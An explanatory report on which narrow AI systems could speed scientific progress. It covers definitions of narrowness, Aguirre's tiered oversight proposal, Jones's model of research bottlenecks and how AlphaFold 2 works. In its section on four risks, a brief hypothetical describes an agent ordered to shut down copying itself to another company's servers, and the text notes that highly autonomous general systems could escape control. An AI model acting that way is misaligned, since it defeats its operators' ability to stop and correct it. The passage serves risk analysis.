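# Which kinds of narrow AI could speed up technological progress, and which carry the least risk

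## What makes an AI system narrow

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins the history of such programs in science with DENDRAL, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1960s and 1970s to infer the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings. General-purpose systems, which can do many unrelated tasks, became available to most researchers only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a date that *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) treats as a turning point for research. Laboratories now use both kinds, and policy writers have begun to ask whether narrow systems could deliver much of the technological progress that people expect from AI with less of the risk. The answer depends partly on what counts as narrow, and people use the word in several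 ways.

Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to calculate an output from an input. A training program sets the weights. It feeds the network examples, scores its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, repeating this process a huge number of times. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the example of image recognition, where the network outputs a probability for each possible label. The score depends on the probability of the correct label, and each adjustment raises that probability for the next attempt.

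Whether an AI system is narrow depends on what the finished system can do, and very little on the number of things its developers trained it on. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that developers train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and then train further with human ratings of their answers. Some people have called these models narrow because predicting words is a single task. Aguirre rightly considers this misleading. Text contains arithmetic, chemistry, legal argument and computer code, and a network that predicts all of it well has to acquire some competence in each.

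### Breadth, ability and freedom to act

When people call an AI system powerful, they may mean that it can do many things, that it does something very well, or that it works without supervision. Breadth, ability and freedom to act are separate properties. A chess program has superhuman ability at one task. A small language model will attempt almost any question but answers many of them badly. A bidding program in an online auction spends money without supervision but can only bid.

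*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) ranks AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do, and treats autonomy as a choice about how people deploy them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) If that is correct, a developer can give an existing system more freedom without making it more capable, and a safety judgement about the model alone will not reflect the change.

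*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws finer distinctions about a system's freedom. Alongside generality, it distinguishes autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes efficacy as the ability to interact directly with an environment. Goal complexity is the ability to break a large aim into smaller ones and plan over long periods. The distinction between autonomy and efficacy matters in a laboratory, where a program that selects the next experiment and a robot that performs it may need equally little supervision, but only the robot handles materials directly and could spill them.

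Autonomy also has an older meaning. In Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observation and learning. By that definition, a network that learned Go by playing itself is more autonomous than a hand-programmed factory robot that runs unattended all night. The robot's kind of autonomy, freedom from step-by-step direction, matters more for risk.

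Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2025 he drew the three properties as overlapping circles for autonomy, generality and intelligence (his word for ability). He places the greatest danger where all three overlap, and proposes to read AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". He argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine with all three at a high level could replace people altogether and could also escape their control. He considers systems in only one circle the least problematic, such as the auction bot, the small language model, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Systems in two circles, in his view, have wider uses and need more careful management.

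An appendix to Aguirre's essay defines a test for each circle. A system has strong autonomy if it performs, or could easily be modified to perform, many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and has a marked ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means expert-level performance at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. Aguirre proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of these properties. A system strong in one might need a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of harm is acceptably low, before release. A system strong in two would have to be registered before training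 and independently audited before release, and one strong in all three would need a government's approval before training starts. Any system above a fixed amount of computing would be forbidden until an international agreement raised the limit.

The diagram is based on reasoning about how such systems would behave rather than on a record of accidents, and Aguirre qualifies it twice. He concedes that pushing any one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be difficult to keep from becoming autonomous. He also says in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, a point that deserves more space. If a narrow, passive system can be dangerous enough to be an exception to the counting rule, then the count measures how hard a system would be to control but misses much of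 the harm people could do with it.

His examples are also dated. In 2025, GPT-4 could serve as an example of a general system that takes few actions on its own. By August 2026, Jedlička was saying that users could deploy Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as autonomous agents to find software vulnerabilities and plan multi-step attacks.

### Narrow systems, general-purpose systems, agents and tools

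A narrow AI system is competent in one domain or at one kind of task, and no instruction can make it do unrelated tasks. Aguirre similarly defines narrow AI as AI that developers train for a particular task or a small set of tasks and that needs retraining for anything else. He adds that narrow AI can surprise people with its results but not with its scope. For example, a top chess program makes moves that nobody could foresee, but it does nothing other than play chess.

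A general-purpose system can do a wide range of unrelated tasks. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses much the same definition, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The boundary between narrow and general systems is not perfectly sharp. Aguirre classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play many different games, as strongly general because it can learn new tasks. But MuZero cannot be instructed to do chemistry, so it is narrow by the definition above.

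An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little human direction. Tool AI informs or assists a human who decides and acts, and it pursues no goals itself. A system's freedom to act is separate from its breadth, so agents and tools can each be narrow or general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein model, is a narrow tool, and a self-driving car is a narrow agent. A chatbot that answers questions is a general tool, and it becomes a general agent when its user has it complete a project on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel evidently allow for narrow agents, since they profile both AlphaGo and a Waymo taxi as agentic systems, although their definition of AI agents as systems that act "across multiple domains" would exclude a self-driving car if read strictly.

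Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for a broader class than narrow AI. It can include general-purpose systems, and even competent agents, provided that humans keep guaranteed control of them. An argument for Tool AI in his sense is therefore not necessarily an argument for narrow AI, although the two often appear together. He also doesn't claim that tools are safe, and likens them to a chainsaw, which is dangerous in careless hands, rather than a pet tiger, which is dangerous by nature.

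### Five hard cases

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, has high ability, little breadth and no freedom to act. Humans define its problem, fix the form of its inputs and outputs, choose its training data and decide what counts as success. King observes that this is generally true of predictive models, and concludes that prediction alone does not amount to scientific autonomy. The program has broadened somewhat, and Jedlička sees its successive versions as part of a wider movement towards more universal systems. AlphaFold 3 also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but its task is still to predict structures. AlphaFold is also evidence that high ability does not always require much computing, since Aguirre puts its computing at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's.

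Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, is harder to classify. It learned from DNA across all the domains of life, and Jedlička credits it with sophisticated modelling and design across DNA, RNA and proteins, so people in quite different branches of biology could use it. Aguirre's proposal for liability law reserves "narrow" for systems specifically designed to do a fixed and quite limited set of tasks, and Evo 2 might well fail that test. It passes the test of instruction, because it works on genetic sequences and cannot produce a weather forecast or a contract, whatever the request. It is broadly capable, though only within biology, and has no autonomy. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes plants, animals and humans) out of the training data, which shows that they did not consider the model's restriction to biology a sufficient safeguard.

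AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, puts a general language model inside a narrow loop. Gemini writes candidate programs, and an automatic checker, a program that scores or verifies solutions without human judgement, determines which ones are kept. The system is clearly capable, and its results include an improved procedure for multiplying matrices of complex numbers. Its freedom is limited, because it can run for many rounds unattended but can only submit code for scoring in each one. Its breadth is harder to classify, because the loop accepts only problems that a program can score, but the Gemini model could discuss unrelated subjects such as medieval history if used outside it. AlphaEvolve is best described as a general-purpose system in narrow use, since the restriction lies in the software around the model and whoever controls that software can remove it.

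Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller and more specialised set of data, creates a similar problem. If a company fine-tunes a general chatbot on chemistry, its chemistry improves and some of its other skills may decline. But the training isn't meant to erase those skills, and the chatbot can probably still write the letter that the chess program could not. The closest documented case is Centaur, which Jedlička describes. Researchers fine-tuned Llama, a language model from Meta, on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicts human behaviour better than models built for single kinds of psychological task. It also copes with tasks that were not in its training, which suggests that it still draws on Llama's general abilities. Aguirre expects more such hybrids. A developer might spend half of a computing budget on general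 training and half on a few chosen tasks, and get a system with superhuman skill at those tasks and near-human general competence. A chemistry chatbot therefore has both breadth and ability in its own subject, but it has no freedom to act until somebody connects it to other systems.

Chemists have already made that connection. ChemCrow links a large language model to specialist chemical software. Coscientist, which King discusses alongside it, adds internet search, the ability to run code, and laboratory automation, and it can both design chemistry tasks and perform them. Although the specialist programs are narrow and supply much of the skill, the language model adds breadth and the freedom to plan, so the combined system can have all three properties at once. How much of each it has depends on the language model, and these two systems date from 2023 and 2024, when language models were far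 weaker than they are now. Aguirre sees promise in combining AI components with ordinary software in arrangements that people can monitor, so that only the whole, under strict control, is both general and highly capable. As both his proposal and ChemCrow illustrate, certifying that each part is narrow reveals little about the system built from them.

### Four jobs in research

Two systems with the same breadth, ability and freedom can still do different work for a scientist. Predictive systems estimate a property of something that exists or might exist. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and the materials model MACE-MP predicts the forces between atoms. Design systems do the reverse. The researcher specifies a property, and the system proposes a molecule, protein or genome that should have it. Biologists have already used AI this way to design bacteriophages (viruses that attack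 bacteria) against resistant strains.

A third job is to search for solutions that an automatic checker can test. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, paired a language model with an evaluator that filtered out errors, and it found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics. AlphaProof Nexus similarly searches for mathematical proofs, written in a formal language so that a proof checker can verify them. The last job is to run experiments. A system selects a physical experiment, carries it out with laboratory robots, interprets the measurements and uses them to select the next one. People call these systems self-driving laboratories, and King traces today's versions to Eve, a robot that he and his colleagues built for the early stages of drug discovery.

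The jobs overlap (Evo 2 both predicts and designs), but they differ in how mistakes are detected. A wrong structure or a useless molecule can look good until somebody tests it in the lab. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof before any human reads it. A self-driving laboratory tests its ideas by experiment in every cycle, which requires it to act in the physical world. A system's job does not determine whether it is narrow. Eve and the robotic chemist ChemAgents both plan and perform experiments, but Eve was narrow, whereas ChemAgents is built around a Llama model and can also review the scientific literature.

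Jedlička instead sorts systems by the role they play in research, not by how they work internally. His four categories, in order of increasing autonomy, are specialised scientific AI; assistants, which help with many tasks at a researcher's request; agents, which pursue longer projects with more independence; and hybrid experimental systems, which combine AI reasoning with laboratory robots. He acknowledges that the categories overlap. His hybrid systems correspond roughly to systems that run experiments. His assistants and the agents he names are general-purpose systems, so nearly all narrow AI falls under specialised scientific AI.

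Classing systems as "specialised AI" suits a history of how AI entered the sciences. It is less helpful for comparing the risks of narrow systems, because a materials model and a program that designs toxins would both fall into that class. King's scheme (predictive AI, language-model agents, self-driving laboratories, and integrated "AI Scientists" that form and test hypotheses) has the same limitation. Classifying systems by the job they do separates the materials model from the toxin designer, but it groups a small purpose-built optimiser with AlphaEvolve, even though only AlphaEvolve contains a general-purpose model. Judging a system's risk therefore requires knowing both what it does and what it contains.

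### Four risks

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use a system to cause harm, for example by asking a protein-design program for a more potent toxin. General-purpose systems carry this risk, and criminals already use them in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report. But a narrow system with no freedom to act can also be misused, because the person supplies the goal and takes the actions. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same report, states that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. This does not mean that anyone has used those tools to harm people, but it does show that specialisation alone does not remove the danger.

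Loss-of-control risk is the risk that a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. For example, an agent ordered to shut down might copy itself to another company's servers instead. Aguirre's diagram is most useful for this risk, because the agent would need the freedom to act, the ability to outmanoeuvre people and enough breadth to deal with whatever they tried next. A protein model that returns a structure and stops has no obvious way to do any of this.

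Error risk is the risk that people rely on a system's wrong output. Jedlička's example is "Bixonimania", an invented disease described in preprints (papers posted before peer review) under the name of an invented researcher. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT repeated the false claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. A narrow system can mislead people less noticeably, for example if a chemist spends a year on a drug that fits a protein's predicted shape but not its real one.

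AI-speeding risk is the risk that a system speeds up the development of more powerful AI before anyone can make that AI safe. A program that finds faster ways to multiply matrices is a clear example, since neural networks spend most of their computing on that operation. Aguirre compares the process to the chip industry, where computers have helped engineers design the next generation of chips for decades, but he expects the effect in AI to be far more direct. He estimates that the feedback takes years when it comes from better hardware, and days or weeks when AI systems write their own supporting software. This risk depends much more on the field a system works in than on how broad the system is, so a narrow program that lays out AI chips could carry more of this risk than a general chatbot that drafts emails.

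## How much automating some research tasks speeds the whole

A narrow system does one or a few of the tasks in a research project and leaves the rest to people and other machines. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers identify a mutation that drives the disease, determine the structure of the protein it affects, find a compound that disrupts that protein, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Even if a program could determine the structure perfectly and at no cost, the other tasks would remain. The economist Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) can be used to calculate how much such a program would speed up the whole project.

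In Jones's model, research towards any goal consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory has a fixed budget, which it divides to make progress as fast as possible. It gives a task to a machine only when that costs no more than paying a person for the same output. The effect of AI depends on three quantities: the task share (the fraction of tasks that machines perform), the productivity of machines at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks, written θ (theta).

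θ determines how the outputs of the separate tasks combine. If there are n equally important tasks with outputs r1 to rn, progress is proportional to

[(r1^θ + r2^θ + … + rn^θ) / n]^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a huge improvement at one task greatly raises the whole. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count most. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, so both averages are 1. If the output of one task rises without limit, the ordinary average does too, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, progress comes to depend only on the task with the lowest output. Jones assumes that θ is below zero in research. Jones (2026) points out in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that bottlenecks then keep overall progress finite even if output at some tasks becomes infinite.

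### Better machines at the tasks they already do

Suppose first that machines improve at their present tasks and people keep all of theirs. Jones shows that the rate of progress then rises by this factor:

speed-up = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

λ (lambda) is the factor by which machine productivity rises, so λ = 10 means that machines get ten times as much done for the same money. s is the share of the research budget spent on machines before the improvement. The exponent b depends only on θ and equals one half when θ is −1. The result is the immediate speed-up for a fixed budget, before research moves on to easier or harder problems.

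For illustration, Jones sets θ at −1 and s at one third, because American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending. If machines become infinitely good at everything that people don't already do, λ^(−b) shrinks to zero and the speed-up is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement in the machines, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. A hundredfold improvement gives about 2.0.

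The figure of 2.25 is easier to understand if the tasks are done one after another, so that the project takes as long as all its tasks combined. This is the case when θ is −1. (Computer scientists call the same rule Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer.) When a laboratory divides its budget optimally, tasks that take a third of the money also take a third of the time. If those tasks become instant and free, the project needs only two thirds of the time, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the saved money to the remaining tasks, which then have 1.5 times their old budget and go 1.5 times as fast. Together, the two effects make the project 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast.

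The second half of that gain depends on extra money speeding up the remaining work. A laboratory can hire more people to write code or analyse images, but a bigger budget doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Where the remaining work is mostly waiting, the true figure would be closer to 1.5.

Jones also considers 2.25 too high for AI, for a different reason. The third of the budget that doesn't pay for labour includes buildings, electricity, materials and instruments, and better software doesn't improve a telescope's mirror, for example. If AI performs half of the non-labour tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, the speed-up is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44. That would still make a large difference if it lasted. Productivity in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since the nineteenth century, and Jones calculates that 2.6% a year, which is 1.44 times as fast, would make living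 standards about 50 times higher after 150 years.

A single narrow tool usually covers much less than half of the machine tasks. By the same arithmetic, a program that instantly and at no cost performs a task that used to take 5% of a project's budget speeds the project up by about 11%. If the task used to take 20%, the speedup is 56%. Under these assumptions, how much of the project a tool covers matters more to a buyer of narrow AI than how far it surpasses human experts.

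### Machines that take over human tasks

Larger gains require machines to do work that people do now. Let ρ (rho) be the fraction of today's human tasks that people continue to do. If machines are infinitely good at everything else, Jones's formula reduces to

speed-up = [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b)

With θ at −1 and machines at one third of spending, the limit on the speed-up is (2ρ/3)^(−2), where ρ is the share of human tasks still left to people. If machines take over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the limit is 4 times. If they take over 90%, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is 225 times. The second limit is so much higher because the tasks left to people used to account for only a fifteenth of spending, and the limit is the inverse square of that share.

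Jones treats a tenfold speed-up as the threshold for "transformative" AI, since the Industrial Revolution raised growth by roughly 10 to 20 times. Setting (2ρ/3)^(−2) equal to 10 gives a ρ of about 0.47, so machines have to take over at least about 53% of human research tasks, which Jones rounds to 50%. At exactly half, even infinitely productive machines give only a ninefold speed-up. Jones calculates that, for a tenfold speed-up, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as today's if they take over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they take over 80%.

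The 53% threshold depends on every telescope, building and reagent also becoming infinitely productive. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, as in the example that gave 1.44, the other half still takes a sixth of the original budget. The same calculation then gives a threshold of about 78% of human tasks.

Automation also speeds up research very little if the machines are barely cheaper than people. Suppose machines already do half of all research tasks at a third of the human cost, and then take over the rest at the same saving. Research would be fully automated but only 2.25 times as fast. If the machines had no cost advantage, it would be no faster than before.

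All of these results depend heavily on θ. In the table below, the row for θ = −1 repeats the figures above, and the other rows use Jones's formulas with different values of θ, keeping machines at one third of spending.

| θ | Infinitely good machines at all present non-labour tasks | Infinitely good machines at half of those tasks | Human tasks that infinitely good machines must also take over for a tenfold speed-up |
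|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 (weaker bottlenecks) | 3.4 times | 1.7 times | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 times | 1.44 times | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 68% |
| Minus infinity (only the worst task counts) | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 85% |

Solar cells, drugs and spacecraft each have their own research process, with its own bottlenecks. Across the whole economy, Jones notes, the slowest-improving parts limit overall growth more than the fastest-improving parts raise it. A tenfold speed-up in a few fields would therefore not speed up economic growth tenfold.

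### A drug programme

The following figures are invented for illustration. A company develops drugs in programmes that last twelve years, of which it spends one year designing the molecule and eleven testing it. Ten programmes in every hundred produce a drug that passes its clinical trials. The company buys a program that does the design work overnight, so a programme now takes eleven years. In the time that it used to need for eleven programmes it can complete twelve, a gain of about 9%. (If design had also taken a twelfth of the money, and the company could use the savings to hurry the tests, Jones's formula would give 19%.)

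Suppose instead that the program saves no time but designs better molecules, so that twenty drug programmes in every hundred succeed instead of ten. The company gets twice as many drugs from the same number of trials. Both programs are narrow and do the same task, but the second is worth far more because it reduces waste in the eleven expensive years that follow. A tool that identified failures before the trials began would also help, by saving what the company would have spent on them. Clinical results will have to show whether AI-designed molecules succeed more often. The example is also simplified, since real failures often come early and cost less than successes.

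Jones's formula has no term for this second kind of gain, because in his model doing one task better does not make another task more productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, allow for it by dividing research into four stages (generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing) and multiplying the productivity of the stages together. Productivity in design is the chance that a proposed design passes its test. If one molecule in a thousand works, a team needs about a thousand tests to find it, and an AI model that raises the chance to one in ten reduces that to about ten tests.

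When output is the product of several stages, doubling any one stage doubles the output, however small its share of the budget. Narrow tools therefore look much better in this model than in Jones's. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a company whose drugs succeed 10% of the time can gain at most a factor of ten from better designs. Jones's model fits a program that does an existing task faster or more cheaply, while the product of stages fits one that raises the odds of success in a later stage.

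### How firm the assumptions are

Jones's best evidence for θ comes from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they estimated θ from differences between the people on each project, not between the machines. A brilliant colleague may make up for a weak one more or less easily than a brilliant program makes up for a slow experiment, so −1 is a sensible starting point but not a measurement of what AI does in any field. Jones proposes to measure that by experiment, varying how well AI performs each task and observing the effect on the result.

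He also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Regression is central to economics, but economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to be advancing anything like ten times faster than before. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the naked eye almost without limit, and astronomers are still puzzled by dark matter. In the talk, Jones makes the same point about AlphaFold. Biologists tell him that it is a great achievement, but that most of the steps in designing a drug come afterwards. These examples make strong bottlenecks plausible, but they can't establish the value of θ, because nobody knows how fast economics would have advanced without computers. If its problems were becoming harder, statistical software may have prevented a slowdown.

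The share of research tasks that AI can do is easier to measure, at least in computing. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 test that divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system at the time could complete 21% of them. That number is surely out of date, but the method would work for newer systems, and similar lists of tasks could be written for chemistry or medicine.

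Counting only the tasks that exist today tends to overstate how much of the work machines have taken over, because new tools create new tasks. In comments that Jones reports, the economist Bronwyn Hall observes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important ones. Checking is a common example of a new task. An AI system that answers 98% of exam questions correctly gets an excellent mark, but a rocket does not fly if 2% of its critical parts fail. A laboratory that relies on such a system has to add verification tasks, and people will do some of them.

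Progress may also make further progress harder. Agrawal and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues consistently found falling research productivity across a range of industries and products. Bloom and colleagues call productivity constant only if the same number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth every year, which requires ever larger absolute improvements. Agrawal and colleagues point out that in semiconductors, each researcher may be adding more than before in absolute terms, even though productivity has fallen by this measure.

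AI's lasting effect on anything people track in percentages, such as economic growth or the number of transistors on a chip, depends heavily on how past progress affects the next step. Jones represents this with a parameter, φ (phi), which the evidence from Bloom and colleagues puts below 1 for both economic growth and chips. When φ is below 1, a one-time improvement in AI raises the growth rate most at the start. If φ is 0, for example, each absolute improvement takes the same effort as the last. A 2.25-fold speed-up would then fade as the technology improved, and percentage growth would be back at its old rate once the technology was 2.25 times better. The technology would reach each level sooner, but keeping growth at the higher rate would take further improvements in AI.

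### Searching combinations

The strongest reason to doubt a fixed list of tasks is the way people find new ideas. Many economists think of invention as combining things that already exist. Ten ideas can form 1,023 combinations, and thirty can form more than a billion, so researchers examine only a tiny part of what is possible. As science grows, each person also masters a smaller share of it, which Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In the talk, he shows that researchers who move far from their own field have less success, and that this penalty has grown since the 1970s. An AI system that searches more widely could find a line of research that nobody would have started, as well as speed up known tasks.

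Agrawal and colleagues centre their account on this kind of search. They expect AI to help most in design, and they take three conditions for success from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: a space of combinations too large to search exhaustively, a clear measure of a good result, and enough real or simulated data to train on. A problem given to a narrow system can meet all three, as predicting protein structure did. Choosing a question or forming a new theory rarely meets the second or third. The three economists expect human judgement to remain essential to these tasks for perhaps ten years, though they admit this is an assumption.

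Their mathematics does not settle whether better search could open new fields. They assume that the number of combinations a team can usefully search grows only in proportion to the number of existing ideas, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. They make this assumption because models of combinations easily produce explosive growth, which is hard to find in history. The assumption could hold if AI only improved the odds that a searched combination works, but it might not if AI enlarged the searchable space.

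Early evidence is mixed on whether AI broadens or narrows research. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, from 2018 to 2024, researchers who used AI to help them search drew on more diverse knowledge. Both studies rely on publication data, and more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. Neither study shows that AI caused a new field to open or prevented one from opening.

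### Returns to intelligence and speed limits

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that much larger gains are possible. He agrees that intelligence is limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He still forecasts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly forecasts a century's technological progress in a decade.

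He bases his argument on how uneven progress in biology is. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing or a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress, because each lets biologists measure or change living things in ways they couldn't before. He believes that more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but some 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general. Successful projects often had little money, and many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many able researchers could pursue them in parallel.

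If Amodei is right, research can remove the bottlenecks themselves. A better method might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, which would take a seemingly fixed task off the list. Jones's formula leaves this out because it holds the list constant. But Amodei and Jones are closer in their views of AI than in their numbers. Amodei is describing a general-purpose agent that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out, and he explicitly rejects the picture of AI as a tool for analysing data. In Jones's terms, he assumes a very small ρ, for which the model also gives enormous speed-ups. Forethought's forecast is also about AI that can substitute for human researchers, so neither forecast supports the claim that a collection of narrow tools would have the same effect.

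The evidence for a tenfold rate of discovery is weaker than the reasoning. Amodei himself estimated the two figures, one discovery a year and half of all progress, and it is easy to say in hindsight that a discovery could have come earlier. He also leads a company that sells AI, which Agrawal and colleagues suggest is a reason to discount such forecasts.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as "normal technology", argue that however fast AI methods might improve, putting them to use in the outside world will keep progress slow. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours, because it could play against itself and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because developers could not let unsafe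 cars learn on public roads. Much of the knowledge that an organisation runs on is also unwritten, so an AI system has to acquire it on the job, sometimes separately in each organisation.

New knowledge about people is even harder to obtain quickly. Finding out whether a drug is safe or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies neither will nor should allow such experiments to multiply at the speed of a computer. Putting new knowledge to use also takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. As machines take over some tasks, the value of those tasks falls and people move to others, which extends Hall's point about physics to the whole economy.

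The argument is strongest for medicine and social policy, and much weaker for research that happens entirely on a computer, as AlphaZero illustrates. Jones likewise expects very large gains from superhuman AI in pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. The electricity example is also about a technology spreading through an economy, and a few hundred laboratories can change their habits faster than a country's factories can.

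Amodei and his critics agree that experiments are the main constraint in biology, but they disagree about how far intelligence can reduce the need for them. A narrow system can ease this constraint without replacing the scientist. It may predict a result accurately enough to make the experiment unnecessary, pick out the few candidates worth an expensive trial, or, in an automated laboratory, run many more experiments per week.

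## Systems that predict: proteins, materials and weather

A predictive system speeds up research when scientists can use its answer in place of a measurement, or to decide which measurement to make. The best-studied example is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2020 and released the following July. It does one well-defined task, predicting the structure of a protein, and economists have several years of data on its effects. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that determining one protein's structure by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more.

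### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order cheaply from DNA. Calculating the shape is much harder, because a chain of only 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes, far too many for a computer to try one by one.

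AlphaFold 2 uses evidence from evolution instead. It first searches public databases for related proteins in other organisms, then lines up their sequences so that each column contains the amino acids found at one position. If two positions touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges, a mutation that reverses one charge may stop the protein from working unless another mutation reverses the other. The two columns therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins. This suggests that the positions are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) describes these correlated mutations as the program's main source of information. AlphaFold 2 can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a template, but it does nearly as well without one.

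A neural network then works with two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one of its inferences about the distance and orientation between every pair of positions. It repeatedly updates each table with information from the other. It also compares pairs that share a position, because their distances must be consistent. If A is next to B and B is next to C, for example, A cannot be far from C.

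Another part of the network turns these inferences into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces in the same place, and moves and rotates them in several steps until they form a folded chain. The program then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the calculation a few times to correct errors.

The network is also trained to estimate its own accuracy. It predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the surroundings of each amino acid will match the experimental structure. Researchers commonly treat scores above 70 as usable. A separate measure estimates the error in the relative position of distant parts, since the program can predict both halves of a protein correctly and still get the angle between them wrong. Confidence is usually lower for floppy regions and for proteins with few known relatives, where the alignment contains little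 evidence.

Even AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold 2 also typically predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape it takes when a drug binds to it or its surroundings become acidic.

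### The data that made it possible

DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on the network's own most confident predictions for other sequences. Structural biologists have been adding to the archive since the 1970s, and since the 1990s journals have required them to deposit the structures they publish. The archive now covers around 130,000 distinct proteins. At $100,000 each, measuring them all again would cost about $13 billion, and many attempts would fail. In one large American programme from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the proteins researchers selected reached the archive.

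The evolutionary evidence came from DNA sequencing, which became so cheap that public databases now list hundreds of millions of protein sequences. Fewer than 0.1% of those proteins have had their structure determined by experiment.

The field also had a fair test, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked teams to predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released, so teams cannot score well by memorising the answers. The organisers score each prediction out of 100, mainly by how many amino acids are close enough to their true positions, and they had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020.

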